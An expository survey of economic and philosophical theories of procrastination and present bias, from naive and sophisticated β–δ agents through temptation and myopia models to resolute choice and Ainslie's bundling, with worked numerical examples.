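Foresight can do harm when an agent is tempted to enjoy something too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin change the cinema example so that the person has a coupon for one of the four films and can't afford to see another. The films are still worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, with β at 1/2, but seeing a film is now an immediate reward. An agent with no present bias waits for the last film.

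The naive agent also plans to see the last film, which it values at 6.5 until the day comes. On the first two Saturdays, 6.5 is more than the 3 or 5 it could have immediately, so it waits. On the third Saturday it can have 8 immediately, so it uses the coupon.

The sophisticated agent knows that it would use the coupon on the third Saturday if it still had it. On the second Saturday, it would therefore be choosing between a film worth 5 immediately and one worth 8 a week later, which it would value at 4, so it would see the film worth 5. On the first Saturday, it is choosing between a film worth 3 immediately and one worth 5 a week later, which it values at 2.5, so it uses the coupon on the worst film. It would rather wait for either of the last two films, which it values at 4 and 6.5, but it can't make its later selves wait.

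O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unravelling to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Two players who expect to betray each other in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even a slight present bias can lead to a large loss in this way. Suppose β is 0.95 and a prize worth 1 this week grows by 5% a week for a year, until it is worth about 12 in week 52. Waiting a week makes the prize 1.05 times as large, but the agent gives a future prize only 0.95 times the weight, so it values next week's prize at 0.9975 times this week's. It will therefore take the prize now if it expects to take it next week otherwise. Reasoning back from week 52, the sophisticated agent takes the prize in week 1 and gets 1. The naive agent waits until week 51 and gets about 11.5.

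O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this contrast. If costs are immediate, and costs and rewards have an upper limit, a sophisticated agent's loss approaches zero as β approaches 1, but a naive agent's loss can remain as large as the limit allows. If rewards are immediate, the naive agent's loss shrinks and the sophisticated agent's can remain large.

They don't take the extreme cases literally. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a little uncertainty about the other player can sustain cooperation for many rounds, and they suspect uncertainty might also slow the unravelling between selves. But the analogy is imperfect because each self acts only once and so has no reputation to protect. A self could learn from its predecessors' patience only if it didn't already know its own β.

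The unravelling can also stop when the agent has more than one coupon. Suppose three weekly films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and β is 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticated agent sees the first film and the naive agent sees the second. Now suppose each has two coupons that it must use, with a limit of one film a week. The sophisticated agent knows that if it sees the first film, it will see the second the following week, and it values this pair at 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. If it waits, it will have to see the last two films, which it values at 16. It therefore waits, and gets films worth 32 in total. The naive agent thinks it can see the first film and save the other coupon for the last one, and it values that pair at 16.5. It sees the first film, but then uses the other coupon on the second, and gets films worth 17 in total.

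For the sophisticated agent, waiting in the first week works as a commitment device because it keeps a later self from using up the coupons. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that the effect of foresight depends on whether expecting to give in later makes giving in now seem more or less attractive. Foresight may even lead someone who would ideally use an addictive product in moderation to avoid it altogether, because they know they would lose control.

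### Projects with many steps

On long projects, a naive agent's mistakes can compound. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) asked how badly a sophisticated agent could do. They used the graph model that Kleinberg and Oren had applied to naive agents. The sophisticated agent multiplies the cost of the next link by b, which equals 1/β, and adds the cost of the route its later selves will actually take from there.

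They proved that the agent's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the bound holds at every state the agent could move to next. The agent could take the first link of the cheapest route. That link would feel b times as costly as it is, and the rest of the journey would cost at most b times the minimum, so this option seems to cost at most b times the cheapest route. The agent chooses whichever option seems cheapest, so its choice seems to cost no more than that. Its true cost is no higher than it seems, because the agent exaggerates the cost of the next link. The bound therefore holds at the present state too.

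With β = 0.8, a sophisticated agent's cost is therefore at most 25% above the minimum. In the earlier example, each delay multiplied the cost of finishing by 1.2, so twenty delays raised a naive agent's cost from 1 to about 38. A sophisticated agent would delay at most once, at a cost of 1.2, because a second delay would raise the cost to 1.44, which is above the limit of 1.25.

The bound compares the sophisticated agent with an ideal planner, and a naive agent can still do better than a sophisticated one on particular projects. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case like the following illustration, in which β = 1/2, so immediate costs count double relative to later ones. On one route, the agent pays 100 immediately and then either pays 1 to finish or waits a step and pays 1.9. On the other route, it pays nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects to finish the first route for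 1, so that route seems to cost 201 and the agent takes it. It then delays the last step and pays 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent foresees that delay, so the first route seems to cost 201.9 and it takes the other. Foreseeing a delay that would add only 0.9 leads it to put off the work and pay nearly twice as much as the naive agent.

Kleinberg and colleagues also let the agent give up. They place a reward at the goal, and the agent continues only while the reward seems worth the remaining effort. Unlike a naive agent, a sophisticated one never abandons a project halfway, because it can tell in advance whether its later selves will finish. But it may refuse to start a project that all its selves would benefit from finishing promptly.

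In one of their examples of this, b = 2 and the first stage of a project costs 3. The agent can then finish at once for 3, or wait a step and finish for 5.

- If the reward is 9, a self that had waited would feel a cost of 10 and give up. The middle self therefore can't afford to wait, and finishes for 3. To the first self the project seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9, so it starts.
- If the reward is 10, a self that had waited would finish, so the middle self would wait. To the first self the project now seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11, so it never starts.
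- If the reward is 11, the first self starts despite the expected delay, and the agent pays 8 in total instead of 6.

Raising the reward from 9 to 10 stops the agent because it makes a later delay safe. Removing the option to wait would get the agent started again, so a commitment device here would save the whole project, not just a day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when options can be removed, the smallest set that still motivates a sophisticated agent for a given reward is always a single route. O'Donoghue and Rabin also note that Carolyn Fischer found in 1997 that even sophisticated people could procrastinate substantially on long projects.

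If the agent collects rewards along the way instead of incurring costs, the comparison reverses and a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one, as in the coupon example. A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the largest possible total, while a sophisticated agent may collect a share that shrinks exponentially with the size of the graph. Kleinberg and colleagues show that removing a small, well-chosen fraction of the links at the start can greatly improve this worst case. Agents who foresee that they will take rewards too early may therefore gain the most from commitment.

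### What an agent must believe about its later selves

A sophisticated agent knows its later selves' preferences, but to predict what each will do, it must also know what that self will expect the selves after it to do. In the task that yields 20 a day for ever, two patterns are consistent with the same preferences. Either today's self acts and tomorrow's would wait, or today's self waits and tomorrow's acts. The agent can know β exactly and still not know which pattern it is in.

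A final date, however remote, would determine whether today's self acts. If the agent could do the task on any of 1,000 days, starting today, the last self would act, the one before it would wait, and earlier selves would alternate in the same way back to today's, which would wait. With 1,001 days, today's self would act. It seems implausible that someone's behaviour today depends on whether a deadline almost three years away falls on an odd or an even day.

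The more serious danger is that the agent might switch between the patterns. Today's self could wait because it expects tomorrow's self to act, and tomorrow's self could then switch to the pattern in which it waits and the next self acts. If this continued, the agent would never do the task, even though each belief would be reasonable on its own and no self would be wrong about β. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by assuming that beliefs are consistent across time, so that all earlier selves expect the same thing of any later self. They acknowledge that without this assumption, someone who knew their future self-control problems exactly could still mispredict their own behaviour. Avoiding endless delay therefore depends on coordination between the selves as well as knowledge of their present bias.

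There is also an equilibrium in which each self chooses at random whether to act. In this example, each self does the task with a probability of about 0.75, which leaves every self indifferent between acting and waiting. This does little harm to a fully sophisticated agent, because the expected delay is only about a third of a day.

An agent that is even slightly wrong about β can end up never acting if it expects its later selves to behave randomly. Suppose β is 0.8 but the agent's estimate, β̂, is 0.81. The agent expects its later selves to act with a probability of about 0.8, which would make a self with a β of 0.81 indifferent between acting and waiting. Today's self is slightly more biased than that, and values waiting at about 1,485 and acting at 1,484. It therefore waits, and so does every later self. If the agent expected its later selves to alternate between acting and waiting, the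 same error would delay it by at most a day. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the random strategies unrealistic, and any final date rules them out.

Foresight must also last if it is to limit delay. In the cinema example where the person has to write a report, the first self waits because it expects the second to foresee the third's weakness. If the second self were naive, it would wait too, and the person would miss the film worth 13. If the first self knew this, it would compare 3 with 6.5 and write the report at once. A person who understands their present bias today may therefore be harmed by assuming that they will still understand it next week.

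For tasks with costs, an agent is safer overestimating its bias than underestimating it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if an agent has bias b but believes it is b′, its total cost is at most b′ times the lowest possible cost when b′ is larger than b. When b′ is smaller than b, the worst-case cost grows exponentially with the size of the project, as it does for a fully naive agent.

Economists have often assumed full foresight without defending it. Tyson traces the habit to Laibson's 1997 paper, which called it standard practice to model a consumer as a series of selves in a game and cited three earlier papers. Tyson objects that those papers were meant to correct Strotz's theory of the sophisticated agent and did not address whether real consumers have such foresight. Laibson did offer as evidence that people hold much of their wealth in assets that are hard to sell, but Tyson points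 out that they have other reasons to buy a house. Tyson thinks a satisfactory account of how people decide will probably combine naivety and foresight, and leaves the question of which assumption fits a given case to experiments and other empirical work.

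## The view that delay does not show inconsistent preferences

Naive and sophisticated agents both have preferences that change as a date approaches, but some economists explain delay without any such change. A person with stable preferences might put off a task because resisting temptation is unpleasant, because they misjudge distant benefits, or because they have good reason to expect an easier day.

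### The cost of resisting temptation

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who picks a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning they would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but they know they will crave the hamburger by lunchtime, so they choose a vegetarian restaurant. In the β–δ model, they do this because they would order the hamburger if it were on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer add that the person might order the vegetarian dish anyway, but choose the vegetarian restaurant because resisting the hamburger would be unpleasant.

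In their model, the agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. The function u gives the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. The difference between v for the most tempting option and v for the chosen one is the cost of self-control.

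For example, suppose work has u = 10 and v = 0, and play has u = 4 and v = 5. If both are available, the agent works, because u + v is 10 for work and 9 for play. The menu with both options is worth 10 − 5 = 5, while a menu with only work is worth 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 5 to remove an option it would not choose. If v for play were 7, the agent would play, and the menu with both options would be worth 4, the same as a menu with only play.

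The agent's preferences stay the same throughout. It has one ranking of outcomes, and each outcome includes the options available as well as the one chosen. The agent can therefore rank working with nothing to distract it first, playing second, and working while resisting the urge to play third, without contradiction.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, suggest testing whether an option is a temptation by offering a choice between committing to either option and leaving the decision open. Suppose the options are 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. If an agent on Monday strictly prefers committing to the 30 over deciding on Tuesday, then in their theory the 16 is a temptation. But a sophisticated β–δ agent that expected to take the 16 would make the same choice. The theories differ when the agent is sure that it would resist. A β–δ agent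 values a menu only for what it will later choose from it, so it would pay nothing to remove an option it was certain not to take. An agent that feared a lapse might still pay as insurance, so a test would have to rule out that fear.

An agent that always gives in can't provide this evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer show that if temptation is strong enough, their model reproduces the behaviour of a sophisticated β–δ agent in any problem with finitely many options and no risk. The disagreement is then about welfare. If a person is a series of selves, removing an option may help one self and harm another. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent is a single person who is better off without the temptation. They also judge welfare by people's choices, as is standard in economics. If their model implies that smokers prefer a higher cigarette tax, and smokers vote against it, they would count the vote as evidence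 against the model. An economist who judges welfare by long-run preferences could still say that the tax would help smokers.

The model relies on an assumption that Gul and Pesendorfer call Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them can't be better than A or worse than B. This means that only the strongest temptation on a menu matters. They acknowledge that the assumption excludes cases where temptations add up, which could make the combined menu worse than either of its parts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that it rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

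### Temptation and procrastination

If the agent is tempted only to avoid today's effort, the temptation gives it no reason to wait, because resisting will be just as unpleasant tomorrow. The earlier task costs 100 and yields 20 a day, with δ = 0.99. If resisting the urge to put it off adds 25 to the cost, doing the task today is worth 1,980 − 125 = 1,855. Doing it tomorrow is worth 0.99 times as much, or about 1,836, so the agent acts at once. Unlike a naive agent with β = 0.8, it doesn't expect the effort to be easier to face tomorrow.

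Temptation can cause delay when the benefits of acting vary. Miao (2004), in *Option Exercise with Temptation*, studies an investor who sees a new project value each period and can invest only once. In his numerical example, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, investing costs I = 0.5 immediately, the project pays off one period later, and δ is 0.9. The investor is tempted to avoid the immediate cost, which therefore feels like (1 + λ)I, where λ measures the strength of the temptation. The investor waits for a project worth at least x*, which satisfies

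(1 − δ)[δx* − (1 + λ)I] = δ²(1 − x*)²/2.

The left-hand side is the loss from postponing this project by one period, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from finding a better one. The table gives solutions to this equation.

| Strength of temptation, λ | Lowest value accepted | Average number of periods until investing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 12.3 |
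| 0.8 or more | – | Never invests |

Miao reports much longer waits of 22.5, 36 and 90 periods for the first three cases, but his values for x* don't satisfy his equation. Either way, a stronger temptation makes the investor wait longer, and a strong enough one stops them from investing at all.

An investor with λ above 0.8 forgoes projects worth as much as 0.4 after discounting and costs. This is not endless delay in the strict sense, because resisting the temptation to wait is unpleasant enough that investing seems worse to the investor than never investing. The investor might still welcome a commitment device that removed the option to wait, because there would then be no temptation to resist.

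Gul and Pesendorfer also report that their model gives each decision problem a single value even with an infinite horizon. It therefore avoids the coordination problem that sophisticated selves face when there is no final date.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine describe a similar conflict in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006). They combine a patient long-run self with a series of short-run selves that care only about the present. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but at a cost. The short-run selves never look ahead, so they don't try to outmanoeuvre one another, and the model reduces to one agent maximising its utility minus the cost of self-control. That agent foresees its own behaviour, so it won't wait for ever because it wrongly expects to act tomorrow. As in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the agent would differ from a β–δ agent if it were willing to pay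 to avoid temptations it would resist.

### Blurred views of the future

Laibson, who helped to establish the β–δ model, has also worked on an explanation that needs no present bias. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) study an agent that cares equally about all dates but finds distant events harder to imagine accurately. They compare it to a driver who thinks a distant pothole is small and realises its true size too late to avoid it. The driver hits the pothole because they misjudged its size, not because they care less about the future.

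Suppose an event t periods away has a true value u_t. When the agent imagines the event, it forms an impression

s_t = u_t + ε_t,

where the error ε_t averages zero and has a variance of σ_ε²t, which grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows that events of this kind have an average value of μ and a variance of σ_u². If the values and errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of u_t as

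μ + D(t)(s_t − μ), where D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t).

D(t) is the share of the variation in the agent's impressions that comes from real differences in value. Dividing the top and bottom by σ_u² gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

This is the hyperbolic discount function. If μ is zero, the agent's average estimate is D(t)u_t, as if it were discounting the true value. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who mistook this for a time preference and fitted a discount function to the agent's choices would estimate D(t).

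With α = 1 and μ = 0, the agent's average estimates of the rewards of 16 and 30 match the hyperbolic agent's values on both Monday and Tuesday. The estimates vary, but the agent is more likely than not to favour the 30 on Monday and the 16 on Tuesday.

Yet the agent wouldn't want to bind itself on Monday. Its estimate that day is already its best guess of what it will think on Tuesday, so it has no reason to expect a change of mind in either direction. Only an observer who knows the true values can predict the reversal. If the agent does change its mind, it will do so using better information, which a commitment would prevent it from using. In this example, committing to the 30 would have helped, but the agent can't know that.

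A desire for commitment would therefore be evidence that poor foresight is not the whole explanation. A lack of interest in commitment fits both this account and a naive agent with present bias. Gabaix and Laibson suggest telling the two apart by making the future easier to assess. They predict that people will seem more patient when they know the kind of decision well or have time to think about it, and less patient when distracted. They cite evidence that monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task but very little when the task resembled foraging. They also cite Bisin and Hyndman's study of repeated tasks, but it fits either account.

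Unlike ordinary discounting, the model also predicts that an unpleasant event can seem attractive from a distance. Estimates of distant events move towards the average for their kind, which may be above the true value. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, where μ is 1 and α is 0.1, an event with a true value of −1 seems worth nothing when it is ten periods away, and attractive when it is further off. A person might therefore agree months ahead to something they will dislike. Present bias could make the same event seem less bad from a distance, but it could not make the event seem good.

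Poor foresight can cause long delays. Suppose a task always costs 100, but the agent thinks such tasks cost 50 on average and α is 1. On average, it will estimate tomorrow's cost at 75, so if a day's delay loses 20, it will usually wait. The delay is unlikely to last for ever, because the agent's impressions vary from day to day and sooner or later its estimate of tomorrow's cost will be high enough for it to act. It could also learn from repeated experience that the task costs 100.

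### Waiting for an easier day

Even an agent that resists temptation effortlessly and makes the best possible forecasts may put off a task. Suppose a task costs 10 or 30 with equal chance each day, and each day's delay costs 5. If the agent faces a cost of 30, it can act now or wait until the cost is 10. Let W be the expected cost of waiting. The agent pays 5 for the first day's delay, and then either does the task for 10 or faces the same decision again, so

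W = 5 + ½ × 10 + ½W,

which gives W = 20. A consistent agent therefore waits when the task costs 30 and acts when it costs 10.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open option value. In Miao's example, an investor who faces no temptation rejects every project worth less than 0.78, although any project worth more than about 0.56 would repay its cost after discounting. An outsider who saw only the rejected projects might mistake this for procrastination.

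To tell such waiting from present bias, an observer needs to know the cost on each day. Suppose the cost of delay falls on the following day. A naive agent with β = 0.4 would wait even when the task cost 10, because it would discount the expected later cost of 20 to 8. It would never act, although it would rather act than bear the cost of delay indefinitely. The consistent agent acts on the first low-cost day, and its chance of still waiting halves each day, so it is almost certain to finish.

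The agents' predictions also differ in accuracy. When the consistent agent predicts a 50% chance of doing the task tomorrow, it does the task about half the time, while the naive agent makes the same prediction and never does it. The consistent agent also has a reason to refuse a commitment device. If it bound itself to act tomorrow whatever the cost, its expected cost would be 5 + 20 = 25 instead of 20.

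### How much delay impatience can explain

People often work more on a long project as the deadline approaches, even when they know from the start how difficult it is. Fischer (1999), in *Read This Paper Later*, asks whether ordinary exponential discounting can explain this. In her model, a student must complete a fixed number of hours of work by a given day, and free time is a limited resource, like oil in a well. The student prefers leisure sooner, so takes more of it at the beginning and works more as the deadline approaches.

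The student's daily leisure shrinks at a rate roughly equal to their discount rate multiplied by their willingness to accept uneven amounts of leisure. If leisure shrinks by 1% a day, a student who starts with 20 hours a day away from the project would have about 10 after ten weeks.

This model accounts for several findings from the psychology of procrastination. In the model, students put off unpleasant work more because they give less weight to unpleasantness that comes later, and they start with the easier of two tasks for the same reason. When they don't know how long an essay will take, the more impatient students are more likely to miss the deadline, even if they estimate the work as well as anyone else.

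This view seems to require more impatience than people show in their purchases. Most studies of consumption put people's willingness to accept uneven consumption at one or less on the scale that Fischer uses. At a value of one, a 1% daily fall in leisure requires a discount rate of 1% a day, which she calculates as nearly 3,800% a year. A benefit a year away would then have only about a thirty-eighth of the weight of one today. The higher estimates from real purchases, such as household appliances, are about 300% a year. Fischer notes that figures from long-run saving may not apply to daily use of time. Competing tasks or the effort of getting started could also make work rise steeply without as much impatience.

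A student with consistent preferences would not want to change their future behavior, whatever their discount rate. But Fischer cites a survey by Laura Solomon and Esther Rothblum in which about half of American students called procrastination at least a moderate problem, and 65% wanted to procrastinate less on term papers. A consistent student also wouldn't choose an earlier deadline for its own sake, though Gul and Pesendorfer report that many students did when Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let them.

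Exponential discounting can't produce endless delay. If a task takes the same effort and brings the same benefits whichever day it is done, postponing it only reduces its present value, so the agent either does it at once or judges it not worth doing.

The survey that Fischer cites is evidence that impatience alone doesn't explain delay, but it doesn't establish present bias. A student whose preferences stayed the same could also want to procrastinate less if they found distractions unpleasant to resist.

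## The view that a resolution can be kept without being bound

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice as an alternative to Strotz's precommitment and consistent planning. A person who foresees a change in their preferences can choose the plan that now looks best and later carry it out because they chose it, with no outside penalty for dropping it.

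Suppose again that an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 must choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 15. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 16 on Tuesday, so on Monday it would pay up to 7 to remove that option. A resolute agent also foresees that the 16 will look better on Tuesday, but it decides on Monday to wait and keeps to that decision, so it gets the 30 without paying for a commitment device.

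McClennen's argument for resolution rests on this saving. He was mainly concerned with agents whose attitudes to risk violate the standard axioms. Like agents with present bias, they may want to abandon a plan halfway, and the argument applies to both. To be resolute, an agent must give up what he called separability, the principle that it should judge its options at any point as if it had no earlier plan. A sophisticated agent follows this principle, so it can only predict or constrain its later self.

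The later self can also benefit from saving the fee for commitment. Suppose Monday's self could remove the option of taking 16, with a fee of 3 due on Tuesday. It would do so, leaving Tuesday's self with 15 − 3 = 12. If Monday's self instead trusts Tuesday's self to wait, and it does, Tuesday's self gets 15. But when Tuesday comes, the 16 is still available and Tuesday's self prefers it. It has already avoided the fee, and waiting would give it 1 less than taking the 16.

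### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka described an extreme case of this problem in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If they do intend to drink it, the money will be in their account by morning, and they can keep it whether or not they drink. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would give them a separate reason to drink.

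Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the person either has the money or doesn't, and drinking the toxin won't change that. Kavka concluded that someone who sees this can't intend to drink it, because they know they will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to.

The philosopher David Gauthier, who defended resolute choice, argued that the person should adopt the whole plan, including the drinking, because it leaves them much better off than having no such plan. The person should then drink because they planned to. Critics object that they would be making themselves ill for nothing.

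Ordinary procrastination is an easier case than Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a million dollars just for intending to drink a toxin. Someone who puts off sending a parcel gets the benefits only by sending it, so they have a reason to act when the time comes, even if present bias makes waiting look slightly better.

### Why an intention might resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman's planning theory, which he set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. Someone who has decided to go to the dentist on Friday can arrange a lift and tell colleagues they will be away. If they reconsidered the decision every hour, they would waste effort and nobody could rely on them. Bratman therefore judges habits of reconsidering by how well they serve a person over the long run. A good habit will sometimes lead someone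 to keep an intention that they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it.

This explains why people should ignore idle second thoughts, but a tempted person has often already reconsidered and found that giving in now seems better. Bratman later added a test based on how the person expects to view the choice once the plan is over. On Wednesday, an agent will be glad if it waited for the 30 and will regret it if it took the 16. Bratman thinks this expected regret can justify keeping the plan on Tuesday. It doesn't justify drinking in Kavka's case, because someone who has the million dollars and didn't drink has nothing to regret.

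In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to resist desires they expect to have later. On his account, weakness of will means giving up a resolution too readily. He argues that temptation tends to change what people judge best, as well as what they want. A drinker who resolved to stop at one glass may come to think that a second would do no harm. It can be rational not to reconsider the resolution at that moment if doing so is likely to lead to a bad decision.

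Procrastinators can easily get around this advice. They still intend to do the task and have only changed the date, so they seldom see themselves as giving up a resolution.

### Whether a present self should honour an old plan

In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that what someone ought to do at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time, so an old plan has no authority of its own. Their earlier selves have no more claim on them than other people do. A past decision may still matter as evidence about what is best, or because others have relied on it. But if Tuesday's self really values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, it should take the 16. The result may be bad for the series of selves as a whole, just as two prisoners can each choose rationally and both end up worse off.

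McClennen would reply that resolute agents do better. This is a reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't obviously give Tuesday's self a reason to wait, any more than the million dollars gives a reason to drink. A similar question arises for Bratman's appeal to regret, since Tuesday's self may not care much about Wednesday's regret.

Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, traces the difficulty to the way decision theory divides a person into short-lived agents. Within that framework, the present self can control later ones only by changing their incentives or options. She extends the theory so that the person over time can also be an agent, much as a team can. Members of a team ask what "we" should do, and a self that reasoned this way on Tuesday would wait for the 30. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2024), in *Cooperating with yourself*, apply moral principles to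 savers with β–δ preferences, including the rule that each self should treat the others as it would like them to treat it. Hedden could accept that selves who think like this will cooperate, but he would deny that a self who reasons differently is making a mistake.

The dispute matters less if waiting serves Tuesday's self by its own standards, and Ainslie's theory of willpower describes one way it might.

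### Today's choice as a test case

Ainslie (2008), in *Procrastination*, describes the will as a bargain between successive selves. A person who notices that they keep facing the same kind of choice treats today's choice as evidence of how they will choose in future. If they give in today, they expect to give in next time, so a whole series of rewards depends on a choice that directly settles only one.

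With hyperbolic discounting, this can be enough to reverse the choice. The earlier agent, with weights 1/(1+t), prefers 16 now to 30 tomorrow because it values the first at 16 and the second at 15. Suppose it will face the same choice again in ten days.

| Policy | Value of today's choice | Value of the choice in ten days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient both times | 15 | 30/12 = 2.50 | 17.50 |
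| Impatient both times | 16 | 16/11 = 1.45 | 17.45 |
| Impatient now, patient later | 16 | 2.50 | 18.50 |

If the agent has to choose the same way both times, it prefers to be patient. Ainslie calls this effect bundling. It doesn't occur with exponential discounting. An agent with δ = 1/2 values the two rewards at 16 and 15 today, and moving the choice ten days into the future shrinks both values by the same factor, so the agent still prefers the impatient series. Ainslie reports that experimenters have found bundling in rats as well as people, which suggests that it doesn't depend on cultural ideas about willpower.

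The last row of the table shows why resolutions fail. The agent would most like to take the 16 today and be patient from then on, and it will take the 16 if it can believe that it will be patient later. Ainslie therefore thinks that giving in to an impulse depends on finding a credible excuse. Someone who asks themselves "if not now, when?" can always answer that they will do the job tomorrow, when they are rested. If they begin to doubt that answer, they may do the job today.

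A good excuse has to be rare. Missing an evening's work for one's own child's piano recital needn't threaten the resolution, but missing it for every nephew's football match would. Excuses are easier to spot when a resolution has a clear boundary. Ainslie points out that most smokers eventually quit, while only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Smokers can rule out cigarettes entirely, which dieters can't do with food. The comparison is loose, because smoking and overeating differ in many other ways. Procrastination is closer to eating in this respect, since nobody can do everything today and any rule against putting things off needs exceptions.

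### Whether one lapse predicts the next

The agent in the table will be patient today only if it thinks that doing so makes patience next time much more likely. Waiting today loses it 1, and being patient in ten days gains it about 1.05, so waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of patience next time by about 96 percentage points. If the choice will recur after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, being patient all four times gains the agent 2.39, and waiting needs to raise the chance of patience each time by only 42 points. A longer series therefore allows a weaker link between choices, but some link is still necessary.

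Ainslie uses a thought experiment by John Monterosso to argue that people resist temptation largely because of what resisting leads them to expect of themselves. An angel tells someone who is trying to quit smoking that they will never smoke after today, whatever they do now. They then seem to have little reason to refuse a cigarette today. The same seems true if the angel says instead that they will always smoke after today. The argument relies on readers sharing Ainslie's intuition, and someone might still refuse for the sake of their health that day.

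An experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested the idea more directly. As Bénabou and Tirole (2004) recount in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, each participant first chose between pairs of payments, revealing a pair for which they preferred the smaller payment today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were ten days further off. The experimenters then offered the immediate choice again and told participants that they would face it four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger payment. When the experimenters added that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% switched, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84% switched. Most found a patient series appealing, but many did not think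 that a free choice today would commit them to it.

Bénabou and Tirole build on Ainslie's theory but call him "elusive" about why one lapse should make another more likely. If people remembered exactly how they felt when they gave in, they would learn nothing more from the lapse itself. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people forget how strong a temptation felt but remember what they did, and so judge their willpower from their record.

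A numerical example shows how their model works. On each of two days, someone can relax for an immediate benefit of 3.5 or start work. Giving up halfway through the work brings a later benefit of 5, while persevering brings an immediate loss of 3 and a later benefit of 12. At the start of the day, present bias makes the 3.5 feel like 7. Halfway through, the loss from persevering feels like 6 to a strong-willed person (β = 0.5) and 7.5 to a weak-willed one (β = 0.4). Persevering adds 12 − 5 = 7 to the later benefit, so a weak-willed person who thought only about today would give up.

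The person doesn't know which type they are until they have tried, and can't later recall how it felt. On the second day, they will start work only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they are strong-willed. If they remember giving up on the first day, they conclude that they are weak-willed and relax, which is worth 3.5. Otherwise they start work, which is worth 5 even to someone who then gives up. A weak-willed person who remembers a first-day lapse therefore loses 1.5 on the second day, while the effort of persevering on the first day outweighs its perceived benefit by only 0.5. They will persevere on the first day if they start with enough confidence and have more than a one-in-three chance of remembering a lapse.

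No one binds this person, and at each moment they do what seems best to them, so Hedden could have no objection. Because the person is unsure of their own β, each self also has a reputation to protect, unlike the selves in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model.

Personal rules of this kind seem common. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey of people with retirement accounts in which 37% had a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said they would spend much more without it. But a person who treats every choice as a test of character may refuse a rest that would do them good. In experiments by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, about a quarter of people preferred a prize such as a massage to cash of equal or greater value. Some explained that they would have spent the cash on things like rent.

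Another approach treats the selves as players who meet repeatedly. In a model by de Font-Reaulx (2025), described in the online post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a person's "night" self keeps commitments made by the "day" self to build a reputation. The post notes a difficulty: the model keeps the same two selves from one day to the next, although each day should bring new ones. Bénabou and Tirole have a more general worry about repeated games in which the agent knows its β, because such games have infinitely many equilibria.

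Suppose an agent with weights 1/(1+t) faces a choice between 16 now and 30 later every ten days forever. It will wait if each self expects its successors to wait as long as nobody has lapsed, and to take the 16 ever after if anybody does. It will take the 16 if each self expects its successors to take it regardless of what it does itself. Either set of expectations proves correct, even though the agent's preferences are the same in both cases. The patient pattern is fragile, though, because after a lapse the selves would all like to forget it and start again, and a self that expects this forgiveness has no reason not to lapse.

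### Selves that rightly distrust one another

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* extends the problem to selves with the same goal. The paper came out of the MATS 9.0 research programme, where the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentored its author. One of its examples is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's self would use the rest to work hard, so he stays up late working.

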